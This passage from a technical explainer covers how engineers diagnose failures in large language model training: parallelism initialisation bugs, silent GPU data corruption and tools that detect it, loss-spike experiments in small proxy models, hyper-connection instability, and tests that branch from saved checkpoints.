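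A simple example shows why this could do so much harm. Take two internal units of a layer, one on each rank:

y = d₁·f(u₁·x) + d₂·f(u₂·x)

If u₁ = u₂ and d₁ = d₂ at the start, the two units have the same output and gradients. They get the same updates, so in exact arithmetic they remain copies throughout training. If this happened in every divided matrix, a model with 3 billion parameters would have only about 1.5 billion distinct ones. That fits the team's observation that the model performed much like SmolLM2. But rounding differences may have gradually separated the copies, and the team does not report how similar they remained.

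Adding each rank's number to the seed fixed the problem. Afterwards, the runs with and without tensor parallelism matched in loss and benchmark scores. The team also trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one with SmolLM2's design and one with SmolLM3's. Both now beat the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, and the model with SmolLM3's design did best.

The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores. But the seed only sets the initial weights, so correcting it partway through would not have repaired the model. The team discarded the training on the first trillion tokens, about 9% of the planned total, and restarted from the beginning.

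Hugging Face's earlier small tests had missed the fault. The team had made many of its choices by comparing models with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, also with tensor parallelism. All the models in each comparison had the same fault, so the results still made sense. Two GPUs would have been enough to find the bug if the team had also trained a matching model without tensor parallelism.

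A scaling law might not have helped either. If the small models used to fit it had been trained with tensor parallelism, the forecast would have included the fault's effect, and the large run could have matched it. If the small models had been trained on single GPUs, the forecast would have excluded that effect, and the large run would have shown a positive residual.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Error-correcting codes protect these GPUs' memory but don't catch mistakes in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

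The harm depends partly on which bit is flipped. In BF16, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, an error no larger than ordinary rounding can produce. Flipping the highest exponent bit instead gives 1.7 × 10^38.

Data parallelism then spreads the error. Suppose one of 192 copies computes a gradient of 1,000 while the others compute 0.001. The average is 5.2, and every copy applies the same wrong update. The average doesn't show which copy caused the error, so engineers can't identify the faulty GPU from the updated weights.

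Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, measured the effects of silent data corruption by injecting errors into small models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Some errors produced invalid numbers, others caused brief spikes in the loss, the gradient norm and the attention logits, and some caused a lasting divergence in the weights. Recomputing the latest step whenever a detector flagged a suspicious update limited the damage.

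The location of the error matters as well. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in the calculation of queries and keys had lasting effects on training. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the location mattered less than the size of the numbers involved. These experiments show what an error can do, but the researchers chose when and where the errors occurred, which is not possible with real defects.

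Faulty machines can produce confusing symptoms. In one case at ByteDance, engineers ran the same job ten times from one checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of the runs. The first two runs spiked, the next two were normal, and the later spikes came at different steps. The engineers eventually took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

Repeating a calculation on a faulty GPU may not reproduce the error. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU known to be faulty, and the loss diverged in only one run. Further tests showed that the fault appeared only when the inputs were within certain numerical ranges. Zheng and colleagues took each of their defective GPUs and replayed the work that had first triggered the alarm. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

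Testing new hardware doesn't solve the problem, because the circuits age. In the ByteDance study, only a quarter of the faults appeared during testing before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests catch fewer than 40% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, say that such diagnostic tools catch about 70%. The two papers may cover different tests or different sets of GPUs, but even at the higher rate, many defective GPUs go undetected.

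### Comparing ranks that should agree

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes an open-source tool that looks for faulty GPUs while training continues. The tool relies on data parallelism, which gives several ranks the same part of the model. For example, if four copies of a model are each split across two GPUs, ranks 0, 2, 4 and 6 might hold one half and ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7 the other.

Ranks with the same weights normally process different text, so their results can't be compared directly. SCOUT gives them identical work between training steps:

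1. One rank sends a recorded layer input to its peers, along with the state of its random number generator.
2. Every peer runs the layer forwards and backwards on that input, without changing the real weights or gradients.
3. Each peer condenses the results into 64-bit signatures, which change if even one bit of the result differs (except for very rare coincidences), and shares them.
4. If more than half of the signatures agree, SCOUT flags the ranks that differ.

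With only two peers, SCOUT can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is wrong.

The replay takes little time because most large models consist of N layers with the same structure. A training step runs all N of them forwards and backwards, so replaying one layer takes about 1/N of a step. Testing V versions of the input every I steps therefore adds about

V / (I × N)

to the training time. With 50 layers and three versions every 20 steps, that is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The versions can be the original input, one tenth of it and ten times it, which helps with faults that appear only in certain numerical ranges.

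A test that takes little compute also checks little of the run. In this example, the real run computes 1,000 layers for every three that SCOUT replays. A fault that occurs at random would corrupt about 333 layer computations, on average, before a replay caught one.

Some systems check much more. Lei and colleagues deployed one that tests selected calculations from the training run itself, and it slowed jobs on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, performs every operation twice, which adds 3% to 14% overhead.

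Wang tested SCOUT on 16 GPUs in two machines, using software to create the faults. In 344 trials with corrupted numbers, 64 of them almost undetectable, SCOUT identified the right rank every time. It raised no alarm in 30 runs without a fault. It also found a rank with an artificial delay of 250 milliseconds in all three trials and handled all 150 tests in which training hung or waited for data.

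These results show that the comparison works, but they don't measure how many real defects it would catch. Even for this small setup, 30 clean runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 10%. The tool is also meant for faults that recur under similar conditions, so it can easily miss one that occurs only once.

A majority vote can't detect an error that all the peers share. For example, SCOUT would have missed the SmolLM3 bug. SCOUT compares ranks that hold the same part of the model in different copies, and those ranks were supposed to have identical weights. The harmful similarity was between different parts of the same copy.

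Corruption also makes it harder to choose a checkpoint for recovery, because the latest one may already contain damaged weights. SCOUT restarts a corrupted run only from a checkpoint it has approved based on its replays. In one test, it saved a checkpoint at step 2 and approved it after a clean check at step 4. When Wang introduced an error at step 5, SCOUT correctly returned to step 2. But SCOUT could still approve a damaged checkpoint if the replays fail to detect a fault.

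### Finding one machine among thousands

ByteDance's ByteRobust searches for faulty machines after training has stopped. It divides the machines into groups and runs a smaller version of the same job on each group (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). The smaller job has fewer layers and fewer copies of the model but keeps the original tensor and pipeline arrangement, so the machines still communicate in much the same way.

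Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and number 13 is faulty. In the first round, ByteRobust forms six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second round, it groups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failed groups.

Two rounds are enough to find a single faulty machine if the fault appears in both. An intermittent fault makes the search much slower. If each replay has a 10% chance of showing the fault, both rounds will show it only 1% of the time, so engineers have to repeat or lengthen the replays. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if an error visibly changes the loss only once in 10,000 steps, finding the faulty GPU this way takes nearly three times as much compute as the entire training run.

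SCOUT's comparison is more sensitive because it can detect a single wrong bit, whereas ByteRobust has to wait for the failure to recur. But ByteRobust's replay includes many layers working together and the communication between machines. ByteRobust has also been used in production, including for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent up to 97% of its time on useful training.

ByteRobust uses these replays as a last resort. It first removes machines with obvious faults, then runs hardware tests, restarts the job and, if that fails, returns to an earlier version of the code. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing machines after routine checks resolved 33% of failures, restarting resolved 23%, and returning to earlier code resolved 9%. Only 1.2% required the group replay. These percentages also cover crashes and network failures, so they don't show how often replay is necessary when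 the only symptom is an unexpected loss.

### Machine, code or learning?

The first symptom of a failure can suggest the wrong cause. In one month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 21 illegal memory accesses to hardware or other infrastructure and 41 to code. They also traced three cases of invalid numbers to infrastructure and one to code. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that corrupted a step in routing tokens to experts. The program crashed a few lines later with a message about mismatched sizes, which looked like a programming error, but the code on that line was correct.

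Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence. The table shows the usual result of each test when everything else stays the same.

| Test | Faulty machine | Fault in the code | Failure of the learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same steps on the same machines | Result may vary | Usually the same | The same |
| Use other machines of the same type | Failure disappears | Failure remains | Failure remains |
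| Return to older code | Failure may remain | Failure disappears if the bug is new | Failure remains |
| Split the model across GPUs differently | Failure may disappear or move | Failure may disappear | Failure usually remains |

The first row assumes deterministic software, which gives the same bits whenever it repeats the same calculation on healthy hardware. Ordinary training software often doesn't, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In BF16, neighbouring numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding a second 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

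When thousands of GPUs combine their gradients, the order of addition may depend on which results arrive first, and rounding can make the sum slightly different for each order. Software often does these sums in 32 bits, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them. Each update carries the difference into the next step, so two healthy runs from the same checkpoint slowly drift apart. If the model is already close to instability, the loss may spike in one run and not the other.

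The ten ByteDance runs therefore gave good reason to suspect a machine, but did not prove that one was at fault. Spikes that recur at the same step are more informative. A random hardware error is unlikely to explain the K2-Horizon run in which five of six attempts spiked at nearly the same point. The weights, the data or a bug in the code could each produce that pattern.

Comparing two replays is much more informative when the software is deterministic. If the replays differ in even one bit, engineers can suspect the hardware or a remaining source of randomness in the software. If they match exactly, a consistent bug and a failure of the learning process are both still possible. Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic software changed the time per step by no more than 0.01% in their production system and reduced debugging time by 70%.

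Exact matches also make it possible to find where an error began. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues argue that losses and gradient norms are too noisy for this, since a small error can disappear among millions of operations. They compare two runs bit by bit instead. The method needs a trustworthy second run, because two runs with the same bug will match.

Timing can mislead too. The Celerity fault appeared when the job moved to new machines, but it was in the code.

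Splitting the model differently can expose a bug in parallel code, but it also changes the order of addition, so even correct code won't give bitwise identical results. A developer can load the same weights and batch under both splits, compare the gradients in BF16, and repeat the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding differences should shrink by a factor of roughly 65,000, while a difference caused by a bug usually remains. This test would have missed the SmolLM3 fault, because loading the same weights skips the faulty initialisation. To find that fault, a developer has to compare the parts of each divided matrix before the first training step.

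## Reproducing large-model failures in small models trained from scratch

If the machines and the code are sound, the remaining possible cause is the learning process itself. Finding what went wrong there takes experiments, which cost too much to repeat at full size. A proxy model (a small model trained from scratch to stand in for the large one) makes dozens of experiments affordable, but these help only if the proxy fails for the same reason as the large model.

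### Raising the learning rate

By 2023, several teams had reported instabilities in large transformers that smaller models with the same settings did not show. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of these in small models by raising the learning rate. Their models had between 2.4 million and 4.8 billion parameters, excluding the embeddings and the output layer. By default, each trained for 100,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate rose for the first 5,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve.

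Small models trained from scratch reproduced two failures seen in large models. One was the growth of attention logits, which had disrupted an image model with 22 billion parameters, and the other was the output-logit drift seen in PaLM. QK-norm and z-loss, the remedies used in those large runs, also worked in the small models. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained stably even at a learning rate of 0.3.

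The method works because increasing either model size or learning rate makes training more likely to diverge. Without QK-norm, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as the models grew, so a small model at a high rate could fail like a large one at a moderate rate. The researchers studied slow divergence and excluded brief loss spikes from which training recovers on its own.

### Learning-rate sensitivity

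To compare models, they trained each one at seven peak learning rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. Learning-rate sensitivity is the average amount by which the final loss exceeds the best of the seven:

S = average over η of [min(L(η), L₀) − L*]

L(η) is the final loss on held-out text at learning rate η, and L* is the lowest of these losses. L₀ is the loss before training, so a diverged run counts as no worse than an untrained model.

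Suppose the losses at the first six learning rates are 3.6, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8, and the run at 0.3 diverges. With the 32,101-token vocabulary used here, an untrained model has a loss of about 10.4, so the diverged run counts as 6.9 nats above the best, and S is 1.06. If a remedy brings the loss at 0.3 down to 4.0, S falls to 0.14. A single diverged run dominates the score, so S mostly reflects how many of the seven rates are too high.

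QK-norm considerably lowered sensitivity to the learning rate, but the sensitivity still rose with model size. It rose faster with added layers than with added width. A longer warmup reduced it, especially in the larger models, and so did setting the weight decay independently of the learning rate. μP kept the best learning rate nearly constant across sizes, but it neither reduced the sensitivity nor removed the need for QK-norm.

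A model that learns nothing at any learning rate gets a perfect sensitivity score of zero, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend always plotting the losses as well. Halving or doubling the number of training steps hardly changed the score, which suggests that 50,000 steps were enough to reveal most of what it measures. But a failure that takes 200 billion tokens to build up, like the FP8 divergence, might need a much longer run to appear, even at a high learning rate.

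### Warnings before the loss rises

The forecast described earlier, that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge, relied on the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000. The fitted curve predicted the divergence and also closely predicted the size of that logit in the new model.

Measurements taken much earlier than step 2,000 were uninformative, and much later the unstable runs had already diverged. The forecast also needed a threshold, which came from watching other runs fail. Researchers facing a new kind of failure won't know the threshold in advance, but they can estimate it by forcing a quantity to different sizes in a tiny model, as the team did with attention logits.

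The warning about AdamW's epsilon began with the trend that gradients shrink in larger models, before any failure was known. One reason they shrink is the normalisation just before the output layer, which divides the network's final vector by its typical size. The gradient flowing back is divided by the same number, so if the vector becomes ten times as large, the gradient reaching the layers below becomes about a tenth as large.

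Lowering epsilon helped the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, and raising it from 10^(−8) to 10^(−6) made the loss diverge. These results are good evidence that epsilon caused the problem at that extreme learning rate. The trend showed signs of the problem before anyone had documented it in a large run.

### What counts as a reproduction

Large attention logits, rounding in the output layer, a lag in Adam's averages and a faulty GPU can all make the loss rise suddenly. A small model whose loss curve resembles the large one's may therefore have a different fault. A valid reproduction must show the same internal signs in the same order and respond to remedies in the same way.

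Suppose the largest attention logit in a large run starts to climb at step 40,000, the gradient norm at 41,500 and the loss at 42,000. In a small run at a high learning rate, all of this may happen within a few hundred steps. The shorter timescale doesn't matter if the order is the same. But if the small run's gradient norm jumps while its attention logits stay flat, it has reproduced a different failure.

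The logit experiments by Wortsman and colleagues show why a remedy used for diagnosis should be specific. Models without QK-norm diverged when their attention logits grew, even though the default settings included z-loss. In the tests of output-logit drift, every model had QK-norm, but the failure still occurred until the team added z-loss or, in the larger models, weight decay. Each remedy prevented only one of the two failures, so a response to just one of them helps identify the mechanism. A lower learning rate or a longer warmup makes many kinds of failure less likely, so recovery after either change is much weaker evidence of a particular mechanism.

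Repeating the failure at several model sizes also helps. If a 10-million-parameter model fails only at a learning rate of 0.1 and the large run uses 0.0002, the developer needs some evidence that the learning rate that causes failure drops to 0.0002 or lower at the large model's size. Without that evidence, the small model's failure may come from a real mechanism that has nothing to do with the large run.

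### Stress tests in recent work

Developers now use high learning rates to screen new designs as well as to study known failures. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a stress test that holds the learning rate at multiples of its best value, so that instabilities appear on a moderate budget. The team credits a rescaling in the model's residual connections with making training markedly more stable, which allowed a higher learning rate and a larger batch. The team didn't judge designs by stability alone, because some that looked equal in pretraining differed in later evaluations.

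*Stabilizing Transformer Training Through Consensus* (2026) compares attention with an alternative called consensus by the range of learning rates at which each works. On text, DNA and proteins, consensus worked over a wider range, and the difference was largest at high rates. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) adapts the small-model approach to low-precision arithmetic, using settings chosen to avoid failures that would occur even at 32-bit precision.

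A high learning rate is wrong for some other small-scale tests. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) recommends rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001, when developers use small models to choose training data. They want the ranking of datasets to carry over to the large model, and instability would interfere with that.

### The instability at width 3,072

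Small models can also perform well with a setting that harms larger ones. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) compared two learning-rate rules in six-layer models with widths from 128 to 6,144. One rule used 2/1,024, or about 0.002, for every model, and the other used 2/D, where D is the width. The second rule gives a rate eight times as high as the first at a width of 128, and the same rate at 1,024. The models performed almost identically under both rules up to a width of 1,024.

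At a width of 3,072, the constant learning rate is three times the rate under the 2/D rule. The model trained at the constant rate without QK-norm had a loss spike between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of a 200,000-step run. It recovered, but its final loss was higher than the trend from smaller models predicted. With QK-norm, the spike disappeared and the trend became smooth again.

The constant learning rate was too high for the wide models, and QK-norm removed only the most visible consequence, the instability. Even when all the models had QK-norm, those wider than 1,024 did worse at the constant rate than under the 2/D rule, and the gap grew with width. The 2/D rule also prevented the instability without QK-norm. A change that stops a spike can therefore help identify its cause without correcting everything that is wrong with the run.

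Raising the learning rate at a width of 1,024 might have exposed the spike with less compute, though Xiao did not test this. It would not have shown that the constant rule wastes compute in wider models. A developer would have to compare the rules at several widths to see whether the difference in loss grows with width.

Xiao's third example is harder to explain. A modified recipe used a gated activation function and four times the weight decay, and it rescaled gradients to a standard size before passing them to AdamW. In small models, it lowered the loss and the sensitivity to learning rate. But the original recipe overtook it between 200 and 300 exaflops of training compute (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations). Scaling laws fitted to five models trained with each recipe, using up to 40 exaflops, had predicted that this would happen at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops.

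The cause of that reversal is still unknown, but the reversal shows that a design can be less sensitive to the learning rate in small models and still be the worse choice for a large one. Xiao also found that the best learning rate was far below the highest stable one in every set-up tested. Extra stability at very high rates may therefore bring no benefit at the rates developers normally use.

### Hyper-connections at 27 billion parameters

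An ordinary residual connection adds each sublayer's output to a running vector and leaves the earlier contents of that vector unchanged. (A transformer layer has two sublayers, one for attention and one feed-forward.) Hyper-connections replace the single vector with several parallel ones, usually four, and mix them at every sublayer with a learned matrix H. After many sublayers, the original signal has passed through the product

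H_L · … · H₂ · H₁

If the matrices tend to enlarge the signal, their effects multiply.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported in *mHC* that when DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with hyper-connections, the loss surged at about step 12,000 of 50,000 and the gradient norm became unstable. The gain of the combined matrices, measured by their largest row and column sums, should stay near 1 but peaked at about 3,000.

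Depth can make such a gain grow very quickly. The model had 30 layers, or 60 sublayers, so an average gain of only 14.3% per sublayer would produce a factor of 3,000. At the same rate, the gain would be about 25 in the 12-layer, 3-billion-parameter model that the team also used, and about 120 in its 18-layer, 9-billion-parameter one. A modest imbalance in a shallow model could therefore become a serious one in a deep model even if the individual matrices were no worse. (Real gains vary between sublayers, so this is only a rough comparison.)

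Xie and colleagues developed a version called mHC, in which each mixing matrix has non-negative entries and every row and column sums to 1. Multiplying such matrices gives another matrix of the same kind, so the gain can't build up. mHC reduced the largest gain to about 1.6 and removed the loss surge. Together, the gain measurements and the effect of the constraint make the explanation convincing for this model.

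The experiment doesn't establish that 27 billion parameters is a threshold. The published results for the 3-billion and 9-billion models compare mHC only with ordinary residual connections, so they don't show whether plain hyper-connections were stable at those sizes. Despite the instability, the 27-billion model with plain hyper-connections finished training and beat the version with ordinary residual connections on all eight reported benchmarks, although mHC did better still on seven of them. *DeepSeek-V4* later attributed frequent numerical instability to stacking many layers of hyper-connections, and its models use mHC.

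A comparison at smaller scale could easily have favoured unconstrained mixing, the riskier design. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares several variants of a 24-layer model with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. The three variants with unconstrained mixing finished training with normal losses and averaged 55.8 to 56.2 on five benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for mHC and 55.4 for a version with no mixing. They used a different optimiser from DeepSeek's model and differed from it in other ways, so their success does not contradict the result at 27 billion parameters.

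The team then stress-tested three constrained or simplified designs in a 64-layer model with 230 billion parameters (6 billion active), at ten times the reference learning rate. The mHC version's gradient norm spiked to about 1.9 million, and its loss also spiked. Two versions without mixing stayed stable for all 28,000 steps.

This looks like the earlier hyper-connection failure, but the internal signs were different. In one captured event, a feed-forward sublayer turned an input with a typical size of 0.29 into an output of about 23,000 before any mixing. In another, the mixing made an existing outlier worse. The procedure that adjusts the rows and columns had stopped after its usual 20 rounds with row sums of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the signal's typical size rose from 54,200 to 75,000.

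Extreme values in the feed-forward layers therefore seem to have caused at least some of the problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V4's limits on SwiGLU help by stopping such values before they reach the mixing step. Their test combined great depth, many experts and a very high learning rate, and they say that it does not isolate the effect of any one of these. The test is evidence that mHC has a smaller safety margin than the simpler designs, but it does not show that mHC will fail at an ordinary learning rate.

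### Does size cause outlier features?

Outlier features are coordinates of a model's internal vectors whose values are far larger than the rest. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues reported that these features emerge at around 6.7 billion parameters. In 2023, Ahmadian and colleagues traced them to choices made in training rather than to size alone, so a proxy below that size may still be useful for studying them.

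Both findings could be right. The outliers may have appeared near 6.7 billion parameters in the models that Dettmers and colleagues examined, and a different training recipe might have moved or removed that threshold. Comparing models of different sizes can't settle this if their training settings also differ. A fair test would be to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, then several models of one size with different recipes.

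If the training recipe controls the outliers, a small proxy model trained with the suspect recipe may reproduce them, and changing one setting at a time could reveal the cause. It would also be unsafe to assume that a new model with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters has no outliers, or that a larger one must have them.

### Forking in small repeated datasets

A small run can also fail in a way the large run would not. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that appeared while an automated research agent was modifying a small language model to reduce its held-out loss. The model included n-gram tables, which store a learned vector for recent pairs or triples of tokens and add it to the transformer's input.

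During the first pass through the data, the training and validation losses fell together. When the model saw the same text again, the training loss kept falling, while the validation loss stopped improving or rose. The gap widened abruptly at the start of each new pass. The researchers call this forking, after the shape of the two curves. They reproduced it in an eight-layer model with a training set of about 50 million tokens. Without the tables, the same model had only a small gap.

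The tables cause trouble with rare contexts. Suppose the training text contains a phrase once, followed by the word "cat". Each pass over the text raises the probability of "cat" after that phrase and lowers that of every other word, including words that would be reasonable in new text. In an idealised update of size η, the logit of "cat" rises by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the logit of an alternative with probability q falls by ηq. If p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and η = 1, one update raises the odds of "cat" over the alternative from 6:1 to about 10:1.

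In an ordinary model, training on related contexts helps keep the alternatives plausible. A table gives each context its own vector, which weakens this protection. To test this explanation, the researchers excluded a random 2% of three-token contexts from the training loss after the first pass. During the second pass, the gap on those contexts grew by 0.007 nats, compared with 1.018 when they were included. The gap still grew by about 1 nat on a matching group of contexts that remained in training. This is strong evidence that the damage arises separately within each context.

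More training text made the failure much milder. With 20 times as much text, about 1 billion tokens, the gap was 0.13 nats after two passes and 0.22 after three. From the smallest dataset, 6 million tokens, to the largest, the gap shrank by more than a factor of ten. A developer who rejected n-gram tables because they failed in a small run with repeated text might therefore give up a design that works well in a single pass over a large corpus. This is a prediction, since Yu and colleagues have not tested production-scale models. They also found that larger tables generally widened the gap, so enlarging the tables along with the corpus could cancel some of the improvement.

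A model pretrained on a large corpus can still develop a large gap if it later trains repeatedly on a small dataset. The researchers took the model trained on 1 billion tokens, whose gap was 0.21 nats, and trained it for five passes over a small sample of similar text. The gap grew to 2.46 nats, or to 0.34 nats if they froze the n-gram table. Fine-tuning often repeats small datasets, so a small proxy with n-gram tables should repeat its data about as often as the large model will at the stage being studied. A proxy for single-pass pretraining should not repeat its data at all.

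## Restarting from a saved checkpoint to test a cause

Some failures depend on the particular state a large model has reached after many thousands of steps. A checkpoint contains that state, so engineers can start a new run, called a branch, from it and see whether the failure returns when they repeat the next steps or change something about them. A small model trained from scratch can't reproduce these failures because it starts with random weights.

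### What each branch preserves

| Branch | What stays the same | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Weights, optimiser state, data, code and machines | Almost nothing, though rounding may differ |
| Full-size branch with one change | Everything except the change | Whatever the change disturbs |
| Fewer machines, same batch | Weights, optimiser state, data and, apart from rounding, every update | Faults in the missing machines |
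| Smaller batch | Weights and optimiser state at the start | The noise level of the gradient and the number of tokens per step |
| Fewer layers or parameters | The data and some of the weights | The function the model had learned |

Replaying the run exactly from a saved checkpoint shows whether the failure repeats. If it does, restarting the full-size run from that checkpoint with one change can test a suspected cause. Both need about as much memory as the original run, and usually as many machines, so a smaller run from the checkpoint would be preferable if it failed for the same reason.

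Using fewer machines changes the least. Each machine processes several pieces of the batch in turn and adds up their gradients before the optimiser moves the weights. Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *COPUS*, give the number of pieces as

B / (d × b)

where B is the batch size, d the number of copies of the model and b the number of sequences a copy processes at once. Suppose a batch has 4,096 sequences and 128 copies process four at a time. Each copy then handles eight pieces per step. With 32 copies it handles 32 pieces, so a step takes about four times as long but gives the same update apart from rounding. That is a good trade for a test of a few dozen steps, but a poor one for a test of 10,000.

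### What a smaller batch changes

A smaller batch makes each step take less compute, but it also changes the training by making the gradient noisier. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch one sixteenth as large has four times the noise.

AdamW's saved averages no longer fit these noisier gradients. If the gradient is mostly noise, its typical size is suddenly four times what the running average of squared gradients reflects, so the first updates are up to four times too large. The same lag can cause loss spikes in ordinary training, so a branch with a smaller batch may spike because of the switch itself. The averages also cover less data, because they span the same number of steps and each step has one sixteenth as many tokens. Raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9968 would make the squared-gradient average cover as many tokens as before, but it would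 also adjust more slowly to the new noise.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how large a batch a training run can tolerate. They branched full-size runs from checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. In each branch they multiplied the batch size by k and the learning rate by √k, a common rule for Adam, and trained on 2 billion tokens. They then chose the largest batch size whose smoothed loss was no more than 0.01 nats above that of any smaller one.

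The researchers expected the loss to jump when the batch size changed, because the optimiser state has to adapt, so they allowed 2 billion tokens for it to recover. They assumed that a branch that had recovered by then would stay recovered. To test the results, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model, increasing the batch size according to their measurements. It took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss. Short branches can therefore guide a real run, at least in choosing the batch size.

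When the window is measured in tokens, a run with a large batch has few steps in which to recover. The tolerable batch size levelled off at about 4,096 sequences, or 16.8 million tokens, so 2 billion tokens provide only about 120 steps. That is enough for a running average with β₂ = 0.95 to adapt, but not for one with β₂ = 0.999.

Smaller batches may help reproduce failures. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments for *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that smaller batches made late divergence happen sooner. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that they also made loss spikes appear earlier in a model trained on molecules. An earlier failure shortens the test, but the extra noise from smaller batches could cause a failure that the original run would never have had. Before trusting a small-batch branch, a developer should check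 that it shows the same internal signs as the original run.

The result can also depend on which checkpoint the test starts from. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) describes training runs branched from checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. To imitate a batch 16 times as large, the researchers averaged 16 gradients and updated the weights once every 16 steps. In some directions of the weight space they kept the original small-batch updates, to see which directions caused the larger batch to do worse. For most of training, a few directions accounted for most of the drop in performance. In branches started at steps 11,000 and 12,000, after the learning rate had decayed, the choice of directions made no significant difference, so testing only those checkpoints would have missed the effect.

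### Why a narrower model can't reuse the weights

The 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model is 6,144 units wide, so an entry in a layer's output can be a sum of 6,144 products:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁₄₄x₆₁₄₄

Suppose the first half of the products adds up to 50 and the second half to −49, so the result is 1. A model with only the first half of the width would compute 50. Rescaling can't repair this in general, because the missing half has a different sum for every token. The errors also feed into every later layer.

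The optimiser state has the same problem. A developer can cut AdamW's running averages to the new width, but those averages were computed from the old model's gradients, which differ from the cut-down model's.

One way to widen a model without changing its output is to duplicate an internal unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Narrowing a model without changing its output is possible only if it already contains such duplicates, which a healthy model normally doesn't.

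Removing whole layers is less drastic, because each layer adds its output to a running vector and the width stays the same. But the later layers were trained with the missing layers' outputs included. Removing one layer from a 61-layer model might do little damage, but it would save less than 2% of the memory. Removing half the layers would save a useful amount and badly change the model's function.

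Further training can often repair a cut-down model, but it also changes the weights and may remove the fragile state the developer wanted to study. If the failure doesn't return, the developer can't tell whether it was prevented by a proposed remedy or by cutting down the model.

None of the work covered here directly shows that continuing a large run in a model with fewer layers or parameters can reproduce the run's failure. The experiments by Merrill and colleagues, Google, K2-Horizon and Marin all kept the full depth and width of the run they started from. The closest practice is ByteDance's use of jobs with fewer layers to find faulty machines, but that test doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

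### PaLM's skipped batches

An early example of testing a cause with branches comes from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google published in 2022. Chowdhery and colleagues reported that the loss spiked about 20 times. They responded by resuming from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the data around it, which allowed training to continue.

That remedy changed two things at once. The skipped batches might have been harmful, or the run might have avoided the spike just because it took a slightly different path after the rollback. Restarting from the same checkpoint without skipping any data would have helped tell these explanations apart.

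According to Chen and colleagues, the PaLM engineers also replayed the same batches from different checkpoints and found that they did not cause spikes. The batches alone were therefore not enough to cause a spike, but a spike could still have required both an unusual batch and a model in a fragile state.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested batch-skipping on fast spikes in a 162-million-parameter model. Their software skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the average of the last 1,000 steps, and returned the optimiser to its state one or two steps earlier. New spikes followed within a few steps, and the average output logit kept swinging sharply. The researchers concluded that the instability lay in the weights, the optimiser state or both, and that skipping a batch only postponed the next spike.

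This is good evidence against blaming individual batches, but it doesn't show that rollbacks are useless. PaLM's engineers went back about 100 steps, which gives a run much more time to depart from its original trajectory. The small model also had a very high learning rate and normalisation layers without learned gains, which made it unusually prone to fast spikes.

Some systems skip an update but keep its data for later. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, describes software that randomly mixes the text from a skipped update into later batches. If the loss still spikes, the software lowers the learning rate for that step. This safeguard could also help test whether the text caused the original spike. If the loss rarely spiked again when the text returned, the text alone would be an unlikely cause, though mixing it into other batches also dilutes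 any harmful combination of texts.

### K2-Horizon's repeated resumes

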